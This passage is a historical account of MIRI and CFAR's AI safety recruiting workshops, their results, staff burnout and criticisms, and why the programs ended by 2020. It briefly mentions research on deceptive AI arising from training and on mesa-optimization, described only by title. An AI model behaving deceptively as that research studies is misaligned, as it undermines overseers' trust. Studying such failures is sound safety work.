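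Shlegeris replied soon after the post appeared, agreeing that the situation was awkward and saying he wished he knew how to handle it better. He said he tried to be open with applicants and thought he had warned Arthur about the awkwardness, and Arthur conceded that he might have forgotten. Shlegeris disagreed with describing circling as "being asked to be as honest as possible". He had not given Arthur an answer in Bodega Bay because he first needed to talk to his colleagues.

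Shlegeris also confirmed that the workshop had "made the difference" in the decision. He considered Arthur smart and a good programmer, but had guessed beforehand that Arthur knew too little about AI safety to be a good fit for MIRI straight away. He invited Arthur as a gamble, and concluded at the workshop that his guess had been right. Arthur had suspected that MIRI rejected him for openly doubting the risk. One staff member had told him that his questions showed he did not really understand it. Shlegeris's short explanation does not rule out that both Arthur's lack of background and his doubts counted, and the two are hard to separate in a case like this.

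Arthur was right on the central point that the workshop was part of a job interview for him, whatever its other purposes. The recruiter said so himself. Arthur also replied that he would have liked to know about Shlegeris's low expectations before he travelled, and that he could not remember hearing about them. MIRI could have told him about them without making any decision early.

His account is weaker evidence of what the workshops were like for other people, most of whom were not waiting for a decision about a job. One commenter thought that people at such events generally had a very good time, and that the mixture of social life and hiring had affected Arthur more than most. Another said he had left an AIRCS workshop just as confused as Arthur, but he had actually attended "CFAR for ML" in 2016. Arthur's memory was also unreliable on some details. A speaker who had tried to model the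 nervous system of a worm corrected Arthur's report of the talk, and Arthur wrote that he was starting to worry about how much he had got wrong. He had written as much as he could before the rejection arrived, so that his view of the rejection would not influence the account, and he still said he was glad he had gone.

Salamon thanked him for describing the parts he had found distressing and said his comments made sense to her. She repeated that AIRCS was only partly a recruiting program, and she did not dispute that its two purposes could clash. She wrote that the organisers kept getting feedback of this kind and making small adjustments, and she wondered whether they would eventually find a better format.

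## What did the programs produce, and at what cost?

In December 2017, MIRI planned to hire about ten research staff. It had gained only two a year later but had hired eight by December 2019, and a ninth would bring the research team to 20. MIRI expected to add about ten more by the end of 2021.

CFAR published more detailed figures for AIRCS in a progress report (CFAR, 2019), which counted six graduates whom MIRI had hired. If all six belonged to the group of eight or nine, AIRCS supplied at least two thirds of it. Altogether, 12 graduates had taken jobs or internships in technical safety research, some with other employers, including the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford and OpenAI's alignment team. CFAR thought AIRCS had played a "non-trivial causal role" in nine of the 12 cases. Three of the 12, two of them interns, had since left their positions and were no longer working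 as alignment researchers.

These numbers are small compared with attendance. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* lists eight AIRCS workshops in 2018, and MIRI reported the same number for 2019. At about 15 people each, the 16 workshops had roughly 240 places. Some people came several times, so there were fewer participants than places, but the large majority had not taken a safety job by the end of 2019. CFAR expected more of them to do so, because its earlier programs had often taken a couple of years to affect people's careers.

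The summer program led to fewer documented hires. After the 2015 program, MIRI announced that it was hiring Scott Garrabrant and Mihály Bárász, a former Google engineer. MIRI's *September 2015 Newsletter* (2015) attributes both hires to a successful fundraiser and that summer's workshops. MIRI already knew Bárász, who had attended its earliest workshops and was lead author on a paper that came out of its research.

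### Where some of the participants went

MIRI's *Final fundraiser day* (2015) calls Garrabrant "one of the most impressive attendees" of the program and adds that he was steadily posting new results on MIRI's research forum, so MIRI could have noticed him without the program. He joined the staff and became one of MIRI's main agent foundations researchers.

Ben Weinstein-Raun, who had spent two years as a software engineer at the self-driving car company Cruise Automation, took part in one of the workshops for engineers. MIRI (2018) says this "eventually led to him coming on board", which makes his hire a clearer case of recruitment.

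Evan Hubinger described his path in a Future of Life Institute interview, *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment, and Proposals* (2020). He was running an effective altruism club at his college when he met MIRI staff at a conference, and they invited him to a programming internship. During the internship he attended the summer program, where people discussed "optimization daemons", an earlier name for mesa-optimization. He and some other participants looked into the problem and wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization*. The paper gave him the chance to work with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano at OpenAI, first informally and then as an intern. He joined MIRI's staff in 2019.

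According to his CV, the paper began during his MIRI internship. That fits this account, because all six of MIRI's interns attended the program in 2018. The CV's 2017 date for the internship is therefore probably a mistake.

Hubinger's case is the best evidence that the summer program changed what someone worked on. The program introduced him to a problem and to people who wanted to work on it, though it did not bring him into the field, since MIRI had already chosen him as an intern. MIRI valued the resulting paper highly. Garrabrant, a co-author, considered it as important an explanation of the difficulties of alignment as MIRI's own "Embedded Agency".

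Other names on the list of participants are weaker evidence. Daniel Filan was already a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) when he attended in 2018, so the program can't be credited with making him one. CHAI (2018) lists his attendance among his efforts to teach people new to the field.

### How selection can produce a strong alumni list

MIRI received over 170 applications for 30 places in its 2018 summer program, compared with 50 for 20 places the year before. Entry to AIRCS was also selective. The organisers were looking for people who were likely to become good researchers, so many participants might have done so anyway.

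A made-up example with the 2018 numbers shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that 20 of the 170 applicants will become alignment researchers whatever they do that summer, and that the program teaches its participants nothing. The interviewers are good at recognising the 20 and admit 12 of them. A few years later, 12 of the 30 participants (40 percent) work on alignment, compared with 8 of the 140 rejected applicants (about 6 percent). The organisers could truthfully list twelve successful alumni and say that participants were seven times as likely as rejected applicants to enter the field.

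Neither MIRI nor CFAR had a comparison group that could rule this out. They could have created one by drawing lots among applicants close to the cut-off, for example for 20 places among 40 people, and following both halves. But if one extra researcher is enough to make a program a success, as Soares thought, nobody could distinguish that success from chance in a trial with 20 people on each side.

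CFAR tried to deal with this problem by judging each case separately, and estimated that AIRCS mattered in nine cases out of 12. But CFAR was assessing its own work while asking readers for donations, and it admitted that neither its staff nor the participants were good at predicting what would have happened without the workshops. For 2020 it planned to hire someone to help collect data and to set up an outside advisory board that would publish reports on its progress.

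The same caution applies to CFAR's broadest figure. CFAR counted 66 technical alignment researchers at MIRI, CHAI, FHI and the alignment teams of DeepMind and OpenAI, and found that 38 had attended one of its workshops, including the ordinary ones. It claimed a causal role in at least 15 of those careers. Readers who saw only the attendance figure might conclude that CFAR had trained more than half the field.

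Selection is a weaker objection to the claim that the workshops helped MIRI hire. MIRI used them to choose people, so they could be useful even if the participants learned nothing. CFAR hoped that knowing candidates better would improve the average quality of MIRI's hires. MIRI also rejected at least one candidate, Arthur, on the basis of the workshop. It is less clear whether MIRI could have learned as much from a cheaper trial or a longer interview.

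The number of hires also does not measure the value of their work. CFAR acknowledged that its programs had mainly benefited MIRI, and told readers who thought little of MIRI's research to lower their estimate of CFAR's impact. Much of that research was secret, so outsiders could not judge what the new staff had achieved. Soares reported in December 2019 that progress on the new research directions had been steady but slower than expected. He was disappointed by how much time he had spent clearing up his own confusions, but still expected more exciting results soon.

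### What outsiders thought

An independent reviewer who compared AI safety charities for donors in 2019 considered the AIRCS workshops very valuable. The reviewer thought that one of the field's major bottlenecks was a shortage of ways in for technically talented people, and that workshops like these helped. The reviewer gave little weight to organisations' statements about their research progress, even MIRI's admission that 2019 had been slow, because they thought such statements mostly reflect how inclined an organisation is to promote itself.

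The review is useful because it came from outside both organisations, but it does not solve the problem of selection. The reviewer mainly argued that the field needed such an entry point, which does not show that four days in Bodega Bay made much difference to the people who went.

Funders also supported the programs, though usually as part of MIRI's work as a whole. In February 2019, Open Philanthropy (2019) recommended a grant of $2,652,500 over two years for general support. It listed MIRI's planned activities, which included alignment research, the summer fellows program, workshops for computer scientists and internships. Since MIRI could spend the money on any of these, the size of the grant is weak evidence of what Open Philanthropy thought of the training. Open Philanthropy also made a grant specifically for the AI Safety Retraining Program, and MIRI had used that grant to support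 two people by September 2018.

### Staff time and burnout

MIRI's budget was around $6 million in 2019. Salaries made up the vast majority of it, so flights, food and lodging can only have been a modest part. The programs also took up the time of people who could otherwise have done research, which was probably a larger sacrifice for MIRI. Shlegeris recruited for MIRI alongside his own research, and other MIRI researchers helped run the workshops.

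CFAR's staff had a heavier load. Since 2018 they had spent about a third of their time on AIRCS. Counting the summer program as well, about half of CFAR's workshop output went into recruiting and training people for technical safety research. Staff were at workshops on about a third of their working days and worked nearly all their waking hours there, sometimes staying up late to fix a sudden problem.

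CFAR wrote in its progress report that its "staff burn out regularly." Of the 13 long-term employees who had left by then, five said burnout was a substantial part of the reason. Those who remained had little time to learn or improve at their jobs. For 2020, CFAR was considering a schedule of three three-month sprints, with a month between sprints for staff to rest, study and work on their own projects.

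These figures cover all of CFAR's work since its founding, so they do not show that AIRCS caused more burnout than the ordinary workshops. People also disagreed about the causes. When one reader suggested adding operations staff, a former employee replied that this would have made little difference. This person had worked at CFAR from 2015 to 2018, replaced someone who burned out, and also left fairly burnt out.

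The programs were also demanding for some participants. Salamon thought taking AI risk seriously could disorient a person more than losing a deeply held religion. Some people wondered whether they were still allowed to spend money on themselves, or could no longer enjoy a day at the beach with friends because nothing except AI risk seemed to matter. The AIRCS staff discussed these reactions with participants and tried to teach them not to let the size of the stakes overwhelm their common sense. The organisers therefore knew the subject could be hard on people before critics raised the issue publicly.

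### The criticisms of October 2021

The most serious public criticism came from Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017. Shortly after Zoe Curzi described her bad experiences at Leverage Research, Taylor (2021) wrote in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* that most of what people considered bad about Leverage had also happened around MIRI and CFAR.

Taylor had enjoyed her early work at MIRI and thought she had done some of her best research there. The atmosphere changed in 2017, when MIRI's leaders came to expect advanced AI sooner and much of the research became secret. She and other researchers were told not to ask one another what they were working on, and were supposed to go through an executive to find a colleague with a similar project. She also wanted to publish an estimate of when advanced AI would arrive, but people discouraged her because they thought open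 discussion might hasten its arrival. She came to fear that she could do enormous harm just by thinking or writing the wrong thing.

In October 2017 Taylor had a psychotic break and spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital. She wrote that psychedelic drugs had played a part. In a later post, *Occupational Infohazards*, she argued that MIRI's information security policies had contributed to the break. She recalled an exchange that seemed to imply that MIRI already knew of a working AGI design and that she could come up with one herself on short notice.

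Taylor also reported at least three other psychiatric hospitalisations among people in the immediate social circle of MIRI and CFAR. At least one had worked at MIRI for a significant time, and at least one had done shorter-term work with it. She conceded that such cases were hard to attribute to either organisation, because not everyone involved was an employee and the social circle had no clear boundary.

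Soares answered that he believed Taylor was truthfully reporting her experiences as she remembered them, and that he was sorry about how her time at MIRI had ended. He disagreed with her about some conversations. She had written that he often said "we" must have an AI design nanotechnology to create an emulation of a human being. Soares replied that this was his best concrete idea at the time, not a plan he had much confidence in, and that by "we" he had meant humanity, not MIRI. He remembered that they had regularly misunderstood each other in this way. He did not discuss the rules about secrecy. Taylor thanked him and added a link to his reply to her post.

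Other people who knew the organisations gave mixed accounts. One, who had spent six years at CFAR and then MIRI, had a very different experience but did not think this made Taylor's account false. Another thought Leverage had been far more secretive. A third thought several of the breakdowns involved an excessive fear of doing wrong, made worse by the belief that the fate of the world was at stake. This reader wanted the leaders of both organisations to change people's incentives, and thought adding a class on the subject would not be enough.

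Little of this concerns the training programs directly. Taylor wrote mainly as an employee, and she left MIRI before the first AIRCS workshop in February 2018. The closest link to the programs in her account is a person who had attended several CFAR events, including a fairly exclusive one about AI, and who became very paranoid, attacked a mental health worker and went to jail. Taylor did not name the AI event or claim that it caused the crisis. The crisis apparently happened in 2017, so the event was not an AIRCS workshop.

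The criticisms still matter for judging the programs, because MIRI used the programs to recruit people into the workplace Taylor described. Arthur noticed some of the same caution about discussing AI at his workshop, but his main complaint was that it mixed a retreat with a job interview, and he did not report a breakdown. MIRI's *February 2020 Newsletter* (2020) linked to his account and to the discussion with staff, so anyone considering a workshop could read both.

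## What stopped in 2020, and in what order?

In December 2019, MIRI planned to expand its training. In a fundraising post that month, it announced ten AIRCS workshops for 2020, two more than in 2019, and said it would keep trying new versions of the format. It was also considering a shorter summer program and expected to add about ten research staff by the end of 2021. Soares thought the research was "on a productive track", and noted that sizeable results in this kind of work can be years apart.

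MIRI projected spending of about $6.8 million in 2020, up from around $6 million, and expected its costs to keep rising as its research team grew. It hoped to raise $1 million in December, which would have given it 15 to 18 months of cash reserves, but it raised $601,120. MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020) suggested several reasons for the shortfall, including changes to US tax law and some donors' lack of data for comparing MIRI with other charities.

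The shortfall does not explain why the programs stopped. A few months later, Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $7,703,750 over two years. MIRI called this its largest grant to date, and it was nearly three times the size of the grant Open Philanthropy had recommended in 2019. By December 2020, MIRI had received about $6.4 million that year and saw no need for a formal winter fundraiser.

### The last workshops

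MIRI says on its AIRCS page that the most recent workshops took place in late 2019 and early 2020, before the pandemic, but gives no exact dates. At a rate of ten workshops a year, only two or three could have taken place in 2020 before mid-March.

Around the end of February, LessWrong readers discussed when CFAR should stop holding workshops. *At what point should CFAR stop holding workshops* (2020) cited guidance from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that anticipated cancelling mass gatherings once the virus was spreading within the country. On this reading, CFAR should cancel its workshops once that spread and measures such as school closures began.

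One reader saw "very little danger for now" and thought washing hands would be enough. Another argued that cancelling gatherings only works if nearly everyone does it, because people who stay away from a workshop can still catch the virus from a partner or colleague. A third replied that organisers have to plan workshops months ahead, so they had to consider the future risk as well as the current one.

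AIRCS workshops were particularly unsuited to a pandemic. Participants flew in from around the world, and most slept in shared bedrooms. Much of what the organisers valued about the workshops depended on close contact, which video calls could not easily have replaced.

### March 2020

In March, MIRI largely moved its operations to more rural areas and began to rely more on remote work. Its Berkeley office was unavailable, and many of its researchers spent the year living and working together in quarantine groups.

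MIRI's *March 2020 Newsletter*, published on 1 April, opened with links to information about COVID-19. It contained no notice about AIRCS or the summer program.

CFAR stopped its in-person workshops too. Asked about the organisation's plans in *How is it going with CFAR*, Adam Scholl, who worked there, wrote that CFAR was "on sabbatical" and that its staff were using the time to read and learn. They had meant to spend a couple of months of 2020 this way anyway, which fits the lighter schedule CFAR had been considering because of burnout. They were thinking about online workshops, mentoring by video or helping other organisations, but had not decided on anything.

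MIRI at first presented the interruption to AIRCS as a postponement, and still seems to have expected the workshops to return. On *Apply*, MIRI's form for people interested in a workshop, the organisers promised to be in touch "after the COVID situation dies down". They continued to ask about applicants' favourite topics in computer science, their knowledge of AI safety and the friends who had told them about the workshops. The form has no date, so it does not show how long MIRI expected to resume them.

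### The pause in hiring

Viktoriya's case gives only a rough date for the pause. She applied on 26 February 2020, and Shlegeris promised to get back to her about next steps once she had finished her exercises. Two months later he told her that MIRI was not hiring because of the pandemic, and he promised to contact her when hiring resumed. She heard this in late April at the earliest, and the pause may have begun before then.

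This is one applicant's account of a private exchange, but Salamon, who sat on MIRI's board, confirmed in 2021 that MIRI had been hiring less since the pandemic. MIRI had often started people with an in-person internship. Without internships or workshops, it had lost its usual ways of getting to know programmers before offering them jobs.

During the pause, MIRI still hired at least one person it already knew. Blake Jones joined the research team full-time in July 2020, according to MIRI's *July 2020 Newsletter* (2020). He had spent much of his career on low-level software, including the Solaris operating system and the Oracle database, and had begun a study fellowship at MIRI in late 2019. MIRI had therefore had several months to get to know him, at least some of them before the pandemic, so his hiring does not show that it could assess new applicants remotely.

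Some training also continued on a much smaller scale. Evan Hubinger began mentoring two newcomers that year, Adam Shimi and Mark Xu, and helped them start work in AI safety. Shimi wrote an explanation of "universality", a concept from Paul Christiano's alignment research. Xu wrote about whether ordinary training methods could produce a deceptive AI system, a question closely related to *Risks from Learned Optimization*. This mentoring did not need a venue, but one researcher could mentor only a few people.

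### A summer without the Summer Fellows Program

MIRI published its call for the 2019 summer program on 10 March 2019, five months before the program began. On the same schedule, the 2020 call would have come out in March, the month MIRI left Berkeley. The organisers could have published it later, as they did in 2015.

There is no sign that a 2020 edition of the program took place, in person or online. MIRI's newsletters for March and July contain neither a call for applications nor a cancellation, and CFAR's program page still listed the 2019 edition in July 2025. No formal cancellation is known, so the program apparently just lapsed. MIRI had said publicly only that it was considering a shorter 2020 edition, so it had no dates to withdraw and possibly no applicants to inform.

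This makes the end of the summer program harder to date than the end of AIRCS. The last edition finished on 24 August 2019, nearly seven months before the pandemic stopped in-person events in California. The organisers may have decided against another one in March 2020 or later that spring, or may never have formally decided.

### The strategy update of December 2020

In a December 2020 strategy update, Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief operating officer, reported that senior staff had become more pessimistic about the 2017 research directions, the largely secret engineering work for which MIRI had been recruiting programmers (MIRI, 2020). Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about, the search for an alternative to gradient descent, had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus.

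Soares did not know why the project had failed, and he left three explanations open:

- MIRI had carried out the project badly.
- The problem was inherently too difficult.
- The theory behind the project was flawed.

The answer would have mattered for recruitment, although Soares did not discuss this. If MIRI had carried out a good plan badly, a better-run attempt might still have needed the kind of programmer it had sought at AIRCS. If the theory was flawed, hiring more of those programmers would not have helped. MIRI didn't know which was true, so it had little basis for deciding whom to recruit.

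Soares and Yudkowsky also lost hope because the work was moving too slowly. Soares thought alignment researchers had to succeed before somebody built AGI. A project that would produce a solution in thirty years is no use if AGI arrives in fifteen, so it can make sense to give up on slow research, even if the theory is sound, and move to something more likely to finish in time. This was a stricter standard than the one Soares had used a year earlier, when he accepted that good results might take years.

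The pandemic may have hastened MIRI's move away from its 2017 research directions. Its researchers found that living together in quiet places let them learn sooner whether an idea worked. They ran more experiments on the most important questions and changed course more often as a result. Bourgon described the move away from the 2017 directions as the biggest of these changes. However, Soares was already disappointed with the research results before the pandemic.

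### What changed for the staff

Bourgon said that some of the researchers who had worked on the 2017 directions were leaving MIRI, some were trying to rescue the work, and some were moving to other experiments. He gave no names or numbers. Those leaving had been particularly suited to the research MIRI was giving up. Many at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope in the underlying theory, but trying to rescue the work would leave them less time to look for a better plan.

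Shlegeris, who had chosen the participants for AIRCS, apparently also left MIRI's staff in 2020. He still did some contract work for MIRI, including on job applications. Bourgon did not say whether the departures he described included Shlegeris, whom he mentioned only for a podcast interview and a talk at Stanford earlier in the year.

MIRI had no new plan yet. Its leaders thought they might support a wider range of research, commit to an entirely new approach, or carry ideas from the 2017 directions into a different project. They did not expect to take up work popular elsewhere, because they remained pessimistic about most of the alignment proposals they had seen.

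The budget also suggests that MIRI no longer counted on the steady growth it had planned. A year earlier, it had expected spending to rise with each new group of researchers, but it now estimated 2021 spending at $6 million to $7.5 million, compared with slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020. Part of the 2020 spending went to moving staff and protecting them from the virus, so lower spending in 2021 would not necessarily have meant a smaller team.

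### The mathematical research that continued

MIRI's work on agent foundations continued. Bourgon considered two new frameworks the most interesting public research of the year. One was Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, which grew out of the problem of embedded agency. Garrabrant treated the boundary between agent and environment as one of several ways to describe the same situation.

A Cartesian frame can be drawn as a table. Each row is something the agent could do, each column is a way the environment could be, and each cell contains the world that results from the two. Suppose a person is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The rows are "carry it" and "leave it", the columns are "rain" and "no rain", and the cells are the four possible outcomes. Treating the person's arm as part of the environment would give a different table of the same possible worlds. Garrabrant used such tables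 to define what it means for one agent to be part of another, and for one choice to come before another.

The second framework was infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel. In ordinary Bayesian reasoning, an agent gives each hypothesis a probability and updates it as evidence comes in. The usual guarantees that the agent will learn the truth assume that the true hypothesis is among those it considers. An embedded agent cannot meet this condition because it is smaller than its world. Kosoy and Appel let a hypothesis describe only some features of the environment and leave the rest open. The agent then chooses the plan that does best in the worst case the hypothesis allows. The framework interested MIRI because it seemed to apply to many of the institute's old problems, including decision theory, anthropics and embedded agency.

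Abram Demski and Garrabrant also made a large update to "Embedded Agency" in 2020. Bourgon warned that the public research was not representative of MIRI's work, most of which was still secret. But these public projects were in the subject the summer program had taught, while the research that failed was the work MIRI had used AIRCS to find programmers for. The failure is therefore a more plausible explanation for the end of AIRCS than for the end of the summer program.

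Bourgon did not mention either program in the update. He wrote that small research retreats seemed to produce an unusual number of productive conversations and that MIRI hoped to create a workplace where its own researchers could have some of those conversations every day, but he said nothing about including newcomers. The workshops had stopped about nine months before the update, so it cannot have caused the interruption. Most of the evidence that the research failure kept AIRCS from returning comes from what Salamon wrote in 2021.

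## Why did MIRI not restart the programs?

In October 2021, in an online discussion about how closely CFAR and MIRI were connected, one participant guessed that CFAR had become about 60 percent a hiring ground for MIRI. Anna Salamon replied that this had been true for the previous few years but no longer was. She then gave the fullest known first-hand explanation of why the AIRCS workshops had not come back.

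According to Salamon, MIRI sponsored AIRCS because it had specific research programs to hire for. It paid the workshops' direct expenses and lent some of its researchers to help run them. MIRI had since discontinued those research programs, so it no longer needed the recruits. She called this "the main part of why no AIRCS post vaccines, not just COVID".

Salamon still wanted to run similar workshops, and guessed that some of her colleagues did too, especially if another group would pay the direct expenses or other researchers would help. She invited anyone who could do either to write to her. The new workshops would be less specific to MIRI, because nobody would be recruiting for it.

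She also said that CFAR's plans had become harder to predict. Under a new arrangement called "platform CFAR", CFAR's staff and graduates of its instructor training could use its venue, money and contacts for projects they cared about. CFAR was also paying more people by the hour, so that they wouldn't feel obliged to fill a salaried week with the work CFAR was supposed to do.

Salamon sat on MIRI's board and taught at AIRCS, so she was in a good position to know. But her comment was informal, and she had some reason to stress that CFAR's role as a recruiter was over, because she was answering people who were uneasy about that role.

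Other evidence supports her main point. MIRI spent $5.4 million in 2022, its lowest annual total from 2019 to 2023, compared with $7.7 million in 2020. In 2022, a MIRI staff member told people looking for alignment jobs that Redwood Research, another lab in Berkeley, was much more eager to hire engineers than MIRI was.

Malo Bourgon, who became MIRI's chief executive in 2023, later wrote that MIRI had kept supporting the 2017 research on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022, so "discontinued" was slightly too strong. But a small project does not need a steady supply of recruits.

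### Salamon's answer to an applicant

In 2021, Salamon also explained why MIRI was hiring less, after Viktoriya, the applicant from Russia, asked publicly whether it was still recruiting. One reason was that the pandemic had ruled out the in-person internships through which many people started, so MIRI was mostly filling niche positions, especially ones that suited remote work. The other was that some of its research programs, but not all, were in a period of "regroup and see what makes sense", and MIRI wanted to settle on a direction for them before expanding them.

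She knew of three hires in the previous few months, each to help a different person with a different task. A MIRI staff member confirmed both reasons and added them to the institute's careers page.

In this reply Salamon mentioned the pandemic first and did not say which reason mattered more. In October she gave more weight to the research. The two statements are compatible, because one was about all of MIRI's hiring and the other was about AIRCS. Workshops for 15 strangers at a time are of little use to an institute that hires three assistants for three particular people.

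### What the pandemic explains

The pandemic explains why AIRCS stopped in March 2020, and probably why there was no summer program that year, but it doesn't explain the later years well. CFAR ran experimental workshops in Prague in 2022 (Kingsley, 2025, *June 2025 Experimental Mini-Workshop*), so residential events were possible again and some of CFAR's staff were willing to hold them. MIRI still did not restart AIRCS. A notice now on the AIRCS page says, without giving a reason, that "as of 2023" MIRI was not actively planning any workshops, though it might run more in the future.

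Lack of money did not prevent a restart either. MIRI received large donations in 2020 and 2021 and did not hold another formal fundraiser until 2025. At the end of 2024 it expected to have $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years.

The pandemic may still have had an indirect effect. If the workshops had been running when MIRI lost confidence in its research, somebody would have had to argue for cancelling them, and their supporters could have objected. Because the workshops had already stopped, nobody had to make that argument.

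### The departure of Buck Shlegeris

AIRCS also lost Buck Shlegeris, the MIRI researcher who had done the most to run its recruiting. In a 2019 public Q&A, *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, he said that he chose participants, taught at the workshops, and did most of MIRI's technical interviews for engineers. He could therefore follow a candidate from first contact to job offer.

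Shlegeris left MIRI's staff in 2020, and no public explanation of why is known. According to Redwood Research's *Buck Shlegeris*, he has worked at Redwood since mid-2021. By October of that year he was its chief technology officer, and Redwood had ten staff.

His departure made AIRCS harder to restart, but it was probably not the main obstacle. He was still processing job applicants for MIRI as a contractor in 2021, and the staff member who updated the careers page confirmed that he would contact them after the pandemic. MIRI could also have looked for a successor. According to a former CFAR employee, AIRCS began as a more or less independent project of a few CFAR staff, who only occasionally used CFAR's logistical help, so another small group could perhaps have restarted it with MIRI's money.

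Shlegeris's departure also overlaps with Salamon's explanation. She said that MIRI had lent researchers to AIRCS because it was recruiting for particular research programs, and Shlegeris was one of those researchers. He may have left because MIRI was giving up the research he had been hiring for. If so, his departure was one way the research failure ended AIRCS, rather than a separate cause.

### Does the same explanation fit the summer program?

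No first-hand explanation of why the MIRI Summer Fellows Program ended is known. Salamon's October 2021 statements were about AIRCS. In the same discussion, the former CFAR employee mentioned the summer program as one of the ways CFAR had steered promising people towards MIRI, but did not say why it had stopped.

Salamon's explanation does not fit the summer program well. The organisers had designed it for mathematicians interested in agent foundations, and MIRI kept supporting that research until 2024. If MIRI ended training programs only when it ended the research behind them, the summer program should have continued for several years after AIRCS ended.

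MIRI kept its agent foundations researchers, but its leaders no longer expected the work to succeed in time. According to the staff member who recommended Redwood in 2022, Soares and Yudkowsky thought that MIRI's past and current research was producing results, but too slowly given how soon they expected AGI. They also knew of no new direction promising enough to spend their own time on or to make MIRI's main focus. That left the summer program without a strong advocate among MIRI's leaders.

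MIRI still wanted the kind of person the program had looked for. Its top hiring priority in 2022 was people who could come up with promising new alignment ideas, whom the staff member called "empirically rare". But the advice to them was to post their ideas on LessWrong. If MIRI saw "a shred of hope" in someone's ideas, it would hire the person or help them find funding elsewhere. This was much cheaper than teaching 20 or 30 people for two weeks in the hope of finding one. It also favoured people who already had an idea and the confidence to publish it, whereas the summer program gave participants a day to write up their thoughts and experienced researchers to discuss them with.

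Another obstacle was the inactivity of CFAR, which had taught much of the summer program. The former employee said in October 2021 that CFAR had done little work with the public for two years because of the pandemic. MIRI would have had to find other teachers or drop the part CFAR had taught.

Salamon's aims had also changed. In 2025, when CFAR announced new workshops, she wrote that she had gone through "something of an existential crisis in 2020". She had come to think that some ways of getting many people to share the same information and outlook were bound to be useless, and that she had relied on them too much at CFAR and in recruiting for MIRI. She also thought fear and urgency had contributed to the problems.

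This is a recollection from five years later, but it fits what she wrote in October 2021, when she said that CFAR was taking more care not to organise people into "a common imagined narrative one must pretend to believe". Her doubts applied to the summer program as much as to AIRCS. She was not against all such training, since she offered in the same comment to run more workshops about AI risk.

The most plausible explanation is that neither organisation wanted the summer program enough to revive it. MIRI's leaders had lost hope in the subject it taught, and CFAR was rethinking its work. This is an inference from what both organisations were doing at the time, and is less certain than the explanation for AIRCS.

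### MIRI's turn to policy

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans and debating with other alignment researchers. In 2023 it settled on a new strategy. Bourgon listed three objectives: an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans, communication with a broad audience, and research. He expected policy and communication to take priority over research.

He gave several reasons. MIRI had become even less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some staff had expected. Politicians and the public had also taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. In autumn 2023 MIRI polled most of its researchers about when AGI would arrive, and the median answer was nine years. Someone who discovers alignment at a workshop may need several of those years to become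 a productive researcher.

At least one person at MIRI disagreed. Their dissent, printed with Bourgon's update, argued that research was MIRI's real strength in the medium to long term and that MIRI should hire more people for experimental work. Such hiring might have given MIRI a reason to train technical researchers again.

The new strategy helps explain why neither program returned after 2022. MIRI now needed writers and policy researchers, and it had not used AIRCS or the summer program to look for them. The strategy came too late to explain why there were no workshops in 2021 or 2022.

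Agent foundations research at MIRI lasted a little longer. Bourgon had said that MIRI would continue its alignment research, but MIRI announced in its June 2024 newsletter that Scott Garrabrant and the rest of the team would leave at the end of the month to work independently. MIRI (2024) explained that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had grown increasingly pessimistic that this kind of work would yield significant results in time. MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a different focus or letting it become an independent group for which MIRI would handle restricted donations, but decided it was best to part ways.

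Abram Demski wrote more bluntly in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. He had spent much of his research time in the first half of 2024 discussing the decision, and later applying for grants and jobs. More than a month after losing his job, he had found no funding and was asking readers for small regular donations.

One reader of the newsletter thought the decision was inconsistent, because MIRI wanted governments to halt AI development but was ending its support for research that people would need to do in the time a halt gained. A MIRI staff member replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more. MIRI's leaders thought it was good on balance that agent foundations research existed, but they did not have enough "aggregate hope" in it to keep supporting it themselves.

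In this answer, wanting a field to exist is different from wanting to pay for it. MIRI's leaders may have felt the same about the summer program a few years earlier, although none is known to have said so.

### The governance fellowship of 2026

MIRI did start training researchers again, but in a different subject. Its technical governance team studies how governments could limit AI development and check that others were complying. In December 2025, Brewer and Barnett invited applications for an eight-week fellowship with this team (*Announcing*, 2025). It would pay $1,200 a week for full-time work, and fellows would work mostly remotely after a first week together in Berkeley.

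During that week, each fellow would choose a project from the team's list or design one that fitted the team's plans. The team would then supervise the work for seven weeks. One suggested project was to find out which signals from a computer chip reveal that somebody is training AI on it, even if the operator tries to hide it. Another was to study limits on how fast groups of chips can exchange data with the outside. Large training runs depend on fast connections between many chips, so a strict limit could stop a developer from combining several permitted groups into one much larger system. Other projects were about law and diplomacy, such as whether a US president has the power to halt AI development.

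Brewer and Barnett wrote that one of the main goals was to find full-time staff for the team. This fits Salamon's explanation of why AIRCS ended. MIRI paid for training when it had a research team that wanted to grow, stopped when it no longer had one, and started again when another team wanted to grow. It also had more money to hire with. MIRI reported in *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) that it had roughly tripled its reserves and could be much more confident about taking on new people.

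The fellowship suited newcomers less than the old programs had. Brewer and Barnett wanted people who had experience in research or policy and could work for long periods without much guidance. AIRCS had accepted people who knew nothing about AI safety, and the summer program had taught its participants the subject before they worked on it. The fellowship was more like MIRI's old internships, in which people did real work while the institute decided whether to hire them.

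The summer 2026 fellowship may also have been a single event. MIRI published its reading lists and research tips afterwards, partly because it did not plan another fellowship in the near future. MIRI staff observed in *Recommendations for people getting into technical AI* that promising researchers in this area had usually spent a lot of time learning about it before joining a fellowship. The staff suggested a couple of dozen hours of reading for people who had already taken an introductory course.

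The institute aimed most of its other work in 2026 at the public and policymakers. According to MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), the institute had started a daily news and commentary service about AI, and its staff were calling for a global halt to frontier AI development in newspapers, debates and television interviews.

### CFAR's return to workshops

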